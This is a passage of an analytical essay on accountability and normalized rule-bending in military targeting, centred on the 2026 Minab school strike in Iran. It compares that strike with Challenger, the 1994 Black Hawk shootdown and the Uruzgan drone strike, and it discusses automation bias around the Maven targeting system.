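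The inquiry into a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria shows how a case can go unresolved. Just Security reports that field staff sent their findings to Central Command, whose headquarters failed to review or close the inquiry. The Pentagon later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Central Command also said it could not determine whether 60 of the dead were fighters or civilians, and without a finding that a target was wrong, nobody can be held responsible for approving it.

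Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties for more than a decade and has analysed thousands of strikes, told PBS that the Kabul decision did not surprise him because, in his experience, discipline is often lacking after such strikes. He thinks responsibility lies mainly with the senior leaders who oversaw a faulty process, and less with those who carried out the strike. Lewis did not say what percentage of such strikes lead to discipline, and the US military does not appear to publish a figure.

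Institutions do sometimes punish staff for mistaken strikes. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. Eleven months after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA fired one mid-level employee and gave six others warnings or letters of reprimand. Swan (2000) reports that the six, who included a senior officer and four managers, could not receive a raise or promotion for a year. George Tenet, the agency's director, had told Congress that his staff would not use "stretched resources or time pressures" as an excuse (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

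Both cases were unusual because the victims had powerful advocates. An international medical charity ran the hospital, and China repeatedly demanded punishment for the embassy bombing. A farmer's relatives in Somalia are much less likely to get an investigation. Discipline may also reach the wrong people. The Associated Press's *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports that one CIA officer sued, claiming the bombing could have been avoided if his boss had consulted people who knew Belgrade. His lawyers said the agency had falsely blamed mid- and lower-ranking employees.

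Harsher punishment might not raise *c*. People who fear losing their careers have a reason to hide mistakes, and if the chance of discovery falls by a larger factor than the punishment grows, the expected penalty for a wrong approval goes down.

### How often refusal has been punished

There is little direct evidence that armed forces punished reviewers for delaying a strike. None of the cases in this section includes a reviewer who lost a post, a promotion or a security clearance for holding up a target. Wes Bryant, an adviser in the civilian-harm programme, told Allam that the Pentagon put him on leave in March 2025, but this followed his public criticism of the cuts and had nothing to do with a target. The closest examples are of informal penalties. In Vietnam, a battalion commander cursed at the artillery observer over the radio, and the Israeli officer's superiors shouted for more targets.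 Informal penalties are hard to document, because a commander who passes over a cautious officer for promotion need not record why. Reviewers may also give in before anyone needs to punish them.

Some people have refused and apparently suffered no penalty. An analyst in an American strike cell that worked on Somalia told The Intercept, in the article carried by the Pulitzer Center, that commandos had pressed for a drone strike that he was sure would endanger civilians. He refused to label the people on the screen "adult-age males", and the strike could not go ahead without that label. The commandos raided the site on the ground instead and killed civilians as well as two militants. The analyst expected to appear before a board of inquiry but heard nothing more, and by his account nobody was penalized for the refusal or the civilian deaths. This is the recollection of one unnamed source, and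 other cells may have treated objections differently.

Refusing is easier for someone who does not work for the commander who wants the strike. In 2001 Britain insisted on approving every target for American bombers flying from Diego Garcia, its island territory in the Indian Ocean. Lambeth reports that British officials sometimes refused so late that they disrupted the day's flying programme. More than once, they also vetoed attacks on Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders when the American aircraft had just refuelled from a British tanker. An annoyed American general could not end these officials' careers. Even so, officials in London eventually tired of calls at four in the morning and delegated more decisions to their representative at Central Command.

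In one case an agency openly rewarded doubt. When Tenet punished the seven CIA employees over the embassy bombing, he praised another official for having raised concerns about the target early on, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. By then the bombing had proved the official right. A reviewer deciding whether to hold up a strike doesn't yet know whether their doubts are correct, and in the model *d* is the penalty for having doubted a valid target. To lower *d*, Tenet would have had to praise an officer whose reasonable doubts had let a valid target escape.

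## The Minab school strike and the demand for targets in the Iran war

Before the United States bombed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, two Pentagon databases contained warnings that information on Iranian targets was out of date. CNN reported in July 2026 that senior officers had approved the target lists anyway. The warnings meant that no officer had to be the first to raise a doubt, but acting on them would have delayed the lists.

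The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. By late September the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so public information about the strike comes mainly from unnamed officials, satellite images and outside researchers.

### The strike and its death toll

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the fullest account of the day. When staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Bombs or missiles hit at least five buildings in the surrounding compound, and the school collapsed. Boys and girls studied there in separate rooms, though many reports call it a girls' school.

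Estimates of the number killed range from 157 to 182. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, puts the toll between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. NPR, in an article carried by WYSU (2026), gives at least 165, while Iranian officials have said at least 175. The figure of 182 comes from a CNN report, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. However, the Associated Press describes 168 as state media's figure for all the dead. If that is right, the total of 182 counts the 14 teachers twice.

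### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers beside it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls made its use as a school fairly obvious from above. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an account of CNN's report by the Turkish news site Harici.

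The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military. Just Security traces that classification to the years when the building was part of the base.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found. The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), was years behind schedule. It is unclear whether the analyst also sent a formal request to change the official record.

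A July 2026 letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Pressure to produce targets for the 2026 war cannot explain mistakes made years before it. The *Times* suggests that they happened because Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

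Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, officials briefed on the inquiry could not yet say who had failed to make this check.

The missile seems to have hit its intended target. According to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the school was on the US target list, and a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes it as one of the targets on lists drawn up before the first strikes. A careful estimate of collateral damage would therefore not have protected the school, since such estimates cover only harm around the target.

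Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The centre had been updating it until Hegseth cut its staff. Bryant does not say whether the update would have reached Minab before the war.

### The demand for targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was roughly three times that average. Israel's average in Gaza in 2023 was higher than the US average, at 429 a day over five weeks.

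Planners had weeks to prepare, according to Schiff's letter, but the order for an assault on this scale came only in the last days of February. The timing of the order comes from Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, as summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a partisan American newsletter. Planners could have spent weeks preparing for a smaller attack and then had only days to fill a much longer target list.

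CNN's sources also said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The pressure began in the last phase before the war and continued for weeks after the first strikes, placing a heavy load on Central Command and the analysts who selected targets.

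Those analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish before the war began. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, and left fixed sites for later. When the war began, some records for fixed sites were more than ten years old, including the one for the base beside the school.

It made sense for analysts to update the files on launchers first, because launchers move and can kill American troops. But that order did not oblige Central Command to include sites whose files had not yet been updated in the first day's strikes. The command could have held those sites back until someone had looked at a recent photograph.

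There may have been a military reason not to wait. President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority because it could disrupt shipping, and boats and crews may leave a base once they know a war has begun. That would justify striking the boats early, but it is a weaker argument for striking every building in the compound on the same morning.

Both MIDB and MARS carried alerts that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. According to CNN's sources, senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (CNN, quoted in Common Dreams). Senior officers had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list, and they gave their approval.

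Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders made the decision out of "expediency", because they did not want to hold up the target lists at the start of the war. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen's follow-up article for CNN on 16 July, repeated the finding. Both sources said that ignoring the warnings had contributed directly to the strike.

This testimony closely fits the institutional account of nominal approval. The officers had the authority to refuse and a reason to doubt the files, but they approved the lists because checking would have taken time. Simple trust in a machine does not explain this decision, because trusting the software would have meant being more cautious. CNN's sources report pressure and a shortage of time, but they do not describe a numerical quota or claim that anyone punished an officer for delay.

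The evidence also has gaps. CNN does not identify its sources or say where they work, and people from the agency that supplied the old record would have a reason to stress that it carried a warning. No one has published how many targets had such warnings. If 30 of the first 1,000 did, commanders could have dropped them all and barely changed the attack. If 700 did, commanders would have had to postpone most of the attack to heed every warning, and the warnings would have done little to help an officer tell a school from a barracks. The decision would then look more like a judgment to start the whole war on old information than carelessness about one file.

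### What staff expected Maven to catch

On 11 March, officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. The *Times* explained that Claude, Maven's language model, helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if it did, the military label on the school building predated the model by years.

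Semafor's sources also defended the people who reviewed the target, saying they had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. CNN later reported a warning that the target's file was years out of date, which undermines this defence because such a warning is a reason to look at a new photograph.

Bloomberg's September investigation put more emphasis on the role of software. It drew on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, who listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon simply blames AI, overstates this. The officials were concerned about how people had used Maven. The system had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and it failed to flag old or inconsistent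 intelligence on Minab, as some Central Command staff had expected it to do.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had described such time savings as a benefit. In remarks the Washington Post reported in March, he said that AI tools could finish in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. Both statements could be true at Minab, where a person approved the target, but some of the hours that Maven saved had previously been spent on vetting.

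The officials who spoke in March and those who spoke in September were largely addressing different questions. The March officials were considering whether an algorithm had selected the school, and nothing in Bloomberg's findings suggests that one did. The later findings concern whether people checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. That would be a kind of automation bias, in which a reviewer takes the absence of an alert as evidence that a file is sound.

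Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If MIDB and MARS already carried warnings, staff should not have needed one from Maven. Perhaps the senior officers who saw the database warnings were not the staff who worked in Maven, or perhaps Maven displayed the records without the warnings. The warnings may also have been so common that staff were waiting for something more specific. Each explanation would require a different fix, and only the full inquiry is likely to show which is right.

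*Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the Bloomberg investigation in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, cites a Pentagon official who took part in the inquiry. The official said that the staff had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident. CNN, by contrast, described commanders who knew that the files were old. Both accounts may be accurate for different people, since an officer far from the database could have believed that someone else had dealt with the warnings.

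Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. But after Minab, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers missed.

The change is not an admission of fault, since a company may add a feature because its customer asks for one. Palantir could also be right that nobody had hired it to find old data. But if staff believed Maven was finding old data and Palantir believed that was someone else's job, nobody was doing it. The new functions might also have made no difference at Minab, because commanders who had set aside warnings from two databases to save time could have set aside a third from Maven.

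### The missing civilian harm staff

Central Command once had ten specialists in preventing civilian casualties. Cuts that Hegseth ordered before the war left one full-time employee. Across the Pentagon, such teams lost about 90 percent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. NPR reported that these teams had helped confirm that targets were military. Bloomberg found that no civilian harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

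An illustrative calculation suggests how much checking the command lost. If the team had spent 20 ten-hour days before the war only on the first 1,000 targets, ten people would have had two hours for each target, and one person would have had 12 minutes. Twelve minutes may be enough to look at a recent photograph, but one person could not have kept up that pace for a month while doing the rest of the team's work.

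A full team might still have missed the school. In late 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create its civilian protection centre, but the Minab record stayed wrong through the two years before the cuts. The specialists may not have looked at Iran, because it was not at war with the United States. The cuts removed a chance to catch the error, but how good a chance depends on what the team would have done in the weeks before the attack.

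### Which failures a slower process would have caught

Pressure in February 2026 can explain only the failures that happened then. The table separates those failures from earlier ones and includes a judgment on whether more time before the strike would have helped.

| Failure | When it occurred | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the DIA record after the school separated from the base | From about 2016 | Only if someone used the time to look at new images |
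| The analyst's correction stayed in an unconnected tool | 2019 | Probably not, unless a reviewer knew to search there |
| Analysts did not reach the records of fixed sites | Before the war | Yes |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Before the war | Probably, because their reason was speed |
| Some staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Before the war | Only if they had checked the files themselves |
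| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Before the war | Perhaps, but one person could have covered few targets |

A slower process could have kept errors in the databases from leading to the strike, though it would not have fixed the databases. The decisive check was simple, because the school's new entrances and painted walls were visible in ordinary satellite images.

It is uncertain how long that check would have taken for every target, but suppose 3,000 records needed attention and Central Command could assign 50 analysts to them for ten hours a day. If comparing an old image with a new one took 20 minutes, the analysts would have finished in two days. A full review of five hours per target would have taken them 30 days. The *Times* reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at US combatant commands, so 50 is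 a reasonable assumption, though many of them would have been busy with the mobile targets.

On these figures, weeks of planning left commanders time for at least a quick look at every fixed site, even if the final list grew in the last few days. Reviewers would probably have noticed a school with a sports field, though they would miss a military building that had become a clinic without changing its appearance.

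Commanders could also have struck fewer targets on the first day, which would have required no extra analysts. If they had held back every fixed site with an outdated record, analysts could have kept checking those sites while the air force attacked targets whose records were already updated. The opening strike would have been smaller, and some targets might have moved in the meantime. According to CNN's sources, commanders were unwilling to accept the delay.

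Extra days would not necessarily have gone into checking. If Pentagon leaders had given Central Command another two weeks but also demanded another 1,000 targets, each analyst would have been just as short of time. Earlier reviews of the site had also left the record wrong, even though they were done without the pressure of a war. Lawfare therefore has a good case when it blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not that process uses AI. A longer deadline helps only if someone has the job of checking the old files and the power to keep an unchecked target off the list.

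### What Central Command learned afterwards

The military discovered its mistake quickly. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. Cohen's sources said these stages indicated US responsibility. One of CNN's sources had earlier said officials knew within days that the target was based on "obviously old info".

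The third stage is a wider review of satellite images and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon had still not ordered it by early July, and that they knew of no precedent for this after such a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed and said that both could have gone ahead.

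The investigating general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The US official attributed the long delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits the history of the Minab record. But Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers. The sources thought the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

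US forces struck about 12,000 more targets in the 37 days after the school strike. If other files contained similar errors, commanders outside that small group had less chance to learn how to find them. The Pentagon moved faster after the 2021 Kabul drone strike, accepting responsibility and giving details in less than a month.

CNN's sources linked the caution to a dispute about a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had "obliterated" the programme. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. If the sources are right about the motive, Pentagon leaders avoided a standard review because the last one had produced an unwelcome answer. The case concerns analysts who assess strikes rather than officers who approve them, so it does not show what happens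 to someone who refuses a target.

In May Cooper told the Senate that the school was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. Human rights groups and news organisations had found other cases, according to a *New York Times* report carried by the Miami Herald. Cooper's figure counts only the incidents that reached him, and his command had one full-time specialist left to look for more. The rate it implies, less than one incident per 10,000 strikes, therefore can't be taken at face value as evidence that even hurried reviewers were approving a very good list.

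## How departures from the rules become normal

The senior officers who set aside the warnings before the Minab strike may have known that they were trading accuracy for speed, or they may have seen so many outdated records that a warning no longer seemed a reason to wait. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the second possibility in her study of a space shuttle accident. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed yet. If this happens in a targeting cell, approval can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should.

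### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching at such a low temperature.

A presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA managers had overridden the engineers to keep to the schedule and had broken rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors. Vaughan began with the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts that she studied the three most controversial rule violations closely and discovered, 13 months into the project, that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters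 from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She concluded that the accident was a mistake and not misconduct.

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises how the mistake developed. The engineers at first predicted no damage to the boosters. When a booster came back damaged, they treated the damage as a sign of higher risk, looked for the cause, fixed it and ran tests. They then concluded that the design could tolerate that kind of damage, and widened the range they expected to include it. They only had to compare the next case with that wider range. Most flights showed no damage, so each new case looked like a separate local fault. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the repairs seemed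 to work, because the shuttle kept returning.

Schedule pressure made it harder for NASA to stop and investigate. The agency had won funding for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would earn money from carrying satellites, and long tests would have halted those flights. In Vaughan's account, this pressure was critical, but it worked by shaping what engineers and managers considered reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. They also followed every required procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

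People outside the booster group were in a poor position to correct it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied on each group to analyse its own. They questioned the analysis aggressively but could challenge only what the group presented. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work hides problems even when nobody is trying to hide them. A commander who approves hundreds of targets from short briefs has the same difficulty.

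The day before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. The engineers had rushed to finish their charts, and NASA managers found errors in them and attacked the argument. The company's managers then left the line for a private discussion and came back recommending a launch. The engineers still objected and people at the other sites expected a cancellation, but neither group knew this about the other. All but one of the engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe.

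The engineers had the data to convince NASA, though several later said they had lacked it. Nobody had compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches until after the accident, when two investigators did so and found a clear link. Vaughan argues that NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers from anyone who wanted to launch, but should have accepted an expert's unease as a reason to stop. The same applies to a reviewer who doubts a target file but cannot prove it wrong. If strikes go ahead by default and delaying one requires proof, the command will overrule most reasonable doubts.

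### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, found a similar process in a military accident. He calls it practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect Kurdish refugees. A radar aircraft was supposed to track everything in the zone and warn the fighters about friendly aircraft. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace how several safeguards had stopped working.

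Aircraft entering the zone were supposed to pass from one controller on the radar plane to another. The crews skipped this handover for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border and only briefly, so handing them over twice would have seemed a waste of effort. The helicopters were also allowed to enter before the fighters had swept the zone for hostile aircraft, because they flew so often to a town just inside it. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exception. The helicopters stayed on a different radio frequency, partly because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

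These habits seemed safe as long as the helicopters kept close to the border. On the day of the accident they flew deep into the zone. The controller who was still responsible for them did not know where they were, and their symbol had disappeared from the radar screen. The lead fighter pilot made one fast pass, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and fired without waiting for the approval the rules required.

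The commander of the whole operation believed the protections were working. He often rode in the helicopters and thought the radar crews were tracking them properly. He also flew F-16s with a squadron whose briefings included the helicopter schedules. He assumed the F-15 pilots received the schedules too, but the F-16 squadron's leader had obtained them on his own initiative.

New radar crews arrived for rotations of about 30 days. Experienced staff flew with them at first to explain how people really did things in the zone. This was sensible because the training was out of date, but newcomers could also learn a shortcut as if it were the procedure.

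The case supports Snook's idea, with some qualifications. Leveson and colleagues point out that nobody had written proper procedures for handling helicopters in the zone, so some of the apparent drift was a gap in the rules. They also doubt Snook's explanation that a broken computer terminal disrupted communication between the two controllers, since the helicopters normally stayed with the first controller. There had also been warnings before the accident. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and a week before the accident, close calls caused by poor flight discipline had led to a safety meeting.

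The prospect of credit for shooting down an enemy aircraft may have contributed to the pilots' haste. The commander attributed their urgency partly to the F-16s due to enter the zone soon, whose pilots might have taken that credit instead.

### Rasmussen's model of work under pressure

People who adapt their work could just as easily add a check as drop one, and neither Challenger nor the Black Hawk accident explains why practice usually drifts towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed this to the pressures people feel at work.

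Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails economically, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work becomes unsafe. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes these variations away from economic failure, and the staff's wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary.

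In a targeting cell, running short of targets is the equivalent of economic failure, and the commander notices it the same day. Reviewers notice overwork even sooner, but they may have no way to tell when their checking has become too weak to catch a wrong target. If dropping one phone call from each review saves an hour a day and nothing bad follows, they have a reason to keep the change and then look for another.

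Safety campaigns can counter departures from the rules, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while someone kept up the effort. Adding a margin of safety can also fail, because people adapt to it and use it up. If a targeting cell adds a second reviewer, the first may become less careful, and both checks may end up weaker than the original one.

Rasmussen developed the model from accidents such as the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where separate departments had each tried to save time or money without seeing how their decisions combined. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his description into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift under various conditions. The simulation shows that his account is consistent, but its equations assume the same pressures he did. Testing the model on targeting would require monthly records of how long reviews took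 and which steps staff skipped.

### Talon Anvil and the self-defence rule

The US campaign against Islamic State in Syria may be a case of drift in targeting. Task Force 9, a secret special operations unit, coordinated ground offensives and airstrikes there. Its strike cell, Talon Anvil, carried out a significant part of the air war. People who worked with the cell told The New York Times in 2021 that it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

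Under the full procedure, drones could watch a possible target for days or weeks while analysts tried to distinguish fighters from civilians and military lawyers advised the strike team. The task force could skip much of this by declaring that a strike was in self-defence, even though its soldiers were usually well behind the front line. The rules allowed such strikes to protect local allies as well as Americans, and against people who showed "hostile intent" as well as those already attacking. By late 2018, about 80 percent of the strikes the task force called in were declared to be in self-defence, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Waldman and Paradis apply this figure to US sorties in general, but it covers only this task force's strikes.

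A share of 80 percent does not prove abuse, because local allies did most of the fighting on the ground and could have been in real danger when they asked for help. Strong evidence of drift would be a rise in the share without a similar rise in attacks on those allies, or a growing distance between the targets and the nearest friendly troops, but the data on attacks and distances are not public.

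Many people close to the strikes objected, including pilots and intelligence teams, and CIA officers in Syria took their concerns to the Pentagon's inspector general. A former task force officer told The New York Times that the CIA officers had described about ten strikes in which the unit knew that civilians would die. The former officer said the inspector general found all of them legal. The report is secret, so outsiders cannot check its evidence or reasoning.

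The strike at Baghuz on 18 March 2019 is the best documented case. Islamic State's last fighters in Syria were trapped there in a camp that also held many women and children. Central Command says that local forces reported being close to defeat and asked for an airstrike. A task force officer watched the camp through a drone's standard-definition camera, saw no civilians and ordered the attack. An American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb, then five minutes later dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors.

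Another drone was sending a sharper picture of the same ground to the air operations centre in Qatar. The analysts there could see women and children, but they did not know that the task force was about to strike. One of them wrote in the chat log, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Central Command says the task force did not know about that drone. If so, this was structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, made worse by deliberate secrecy, since the task force sometimes hid its actions from its military partners.

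Central Command called the Baghuz strikes justified. EA WorldView quotes General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the campaign, who blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war" and rejected the claim that the military did not care.

The most detailed defence of the cell comes from Wes Bryant, a former strike controller who later worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. In the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), he argued that strikes in self-defence "are the rules" and not a way around them. He noted that an artillery piece can threaten troops from miles away and that a slow approval could get them killed. He also cited a 2018 military review which found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes had not directly increased civilian casualties. But that review covered strikes from 2015 to 2017, so it cannot settle what happened in late 2018 or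 at Baghuz.

Even if Bryant is right about the rules, the cell may still have drifted. NASA's managers also followed their rules while accepting a growing range of damage. Similarly, staff can apply a phrase such as "hostile intent" to weaker and weaker evidence without changing the regulation. In Vietnam, the battalion commander used a comparable exception to fire on a village by declaring his unit in contact with the enemy.

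### The Uruzgan strike

A rare recording shows how staff can work under such rules. In the early hours of 21 February 2010, American special forces and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village, and a Predator drone followed the vehicles for almost four hours. At 8:46 a.m. American helicopters destroyed all three.

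The passengers were unarmed civilians from the Hazara minority, which the Taliban have persecuted, and were travelling together for safety. Village elders identified 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16. The military's inquiry later released transcripts of the drone crew's conversations and interviews with the people involved. Holder (2021) used them in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* to study how the staff had judged the strike to be lawful.

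The air controller on the ground called the vehicles "bad" as soon as the gunship crew said it was tracking them, and added that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". Holder takes this remark as a summary of the next four hours. The staff had already decided that the passengers were enemies and were looking for evidence that would permit a strike. They needed to establish that the passengers were armed men of fighting age and that the vehicles were moving to attack.

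When the crew could not see any weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. After that, the lack of visible weapons could no longer count in the passengers' favour. The crew eventually reported three rifles that did not exist.

Image analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported at least one child. The drone crew disputed this angrily. Two hours later the pilot told the controller about two "possible children", and the controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes the group had settled on "adolescents", and the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The staff had changed their description although nothing new had appeared on the video.

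The vehicles also turned away from the American troops. The crew first put this down to the direction of the road, and later considered whether the drivers were circling to attack from the side or trying to escape. In either case they assumed the passengers were fighters. By the time of the strike, the vehicles were at least 12 kilometres from the troops and had been heading away for more than two hours.

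In Holder's account, the staff were concentrating on the requirements for a lawful strike, so they had a reason to see evidence that met those requirements and little reason to ask who was in the vehicles. Holder calls this the achievement of compliance, and does not accuse the staff of knowingly calling civilians fighters.

The staff spent almost four hours on three vehicles, so lack of time cannot explain why they never considered that the passengers might be civilians. If an institution gives reviewers more time, they could still spend it looking for reasons to approve.

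Part of the record has a simpler explanation. Troops on the ground were expecting an attack, the intercepted messages seemed to confirm it, and people who are sure of something tend to interpret new facts to fit it. That could happen without any legal checklist. The checklist may mainly have given the staff specific items to look for and, when they found them, a sense that they had tested their belief.

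The transcripts contain one sign that the standard had already slipped, although they cover only one night and so cannot show it slipping from one strike to the next. The rules defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one, but the crew used the term mainly for spotting a weapon. Someone carrying a rifle for protection could meet that narrower test. The inquiry criticised this misuse as a sign that staff did not understand the rules.

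The US military also made an official change in 2005, when it revised its rules to say that an "imminent" threat need not be immediate. This allowed the staff at Uruzgan to treat vehicles driving away as an imminent threat if they might turn back. The term "practical drift" does not fit this change well, because senior officials deliberately rewrote the standard.

The inquiry found no breach of the rules of engagement. It criticised the drone crew for failing to pass on the image analysts' doubts, but Holder notes that it barely examined how the controller had redescribed children as possible fighters. It even praised the controller as the most mature voice on the radio. Holder takes this as a hint that such reasoning was ordinary, but acknowledges that no comparable transcripts exist to test this.

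### Why wrong strikes seldom come back as errors

NASA could inspect its boosters after most flights, and its engineers still misread what they saw. A targeting cell usually has much less to inspect. The strike destroys the building or vehicle and kills the people who could have said who they were, and the area may be too dangerous to visit. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during much of the war against Islamic State, said in remarks quoted by EA WorldView that the military's ability to go and look at a site after a strike was "extraordinarily limited".

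The records can also make a mistaken strike look like a success. Holder cites an intelligence source who told The Intercept that the US military labelled a man killed in a strike an enemy unless evidence proved otherwise. Under that practice, killing the wrong man raises the count of enemy dead, and the cell that chose him appears to have done its job.

Rasmussen identified a further problem in systems with several layers of protection: when one layer fails, nobody sees any effect because the others usually prevent an accident. Suppose a cell receives 1,000 proposals a year, 50 of them wrong, and has three separate checks that each catch 80 percent of the errors reaching them. The cell learns of one in 20 wrong strikes. These figures are invented, but they show how little the cell might notice if one check failed.

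| Checks still working | Wrong strikes per year | Known errors per year | Chance of a year with no known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 | 8% |

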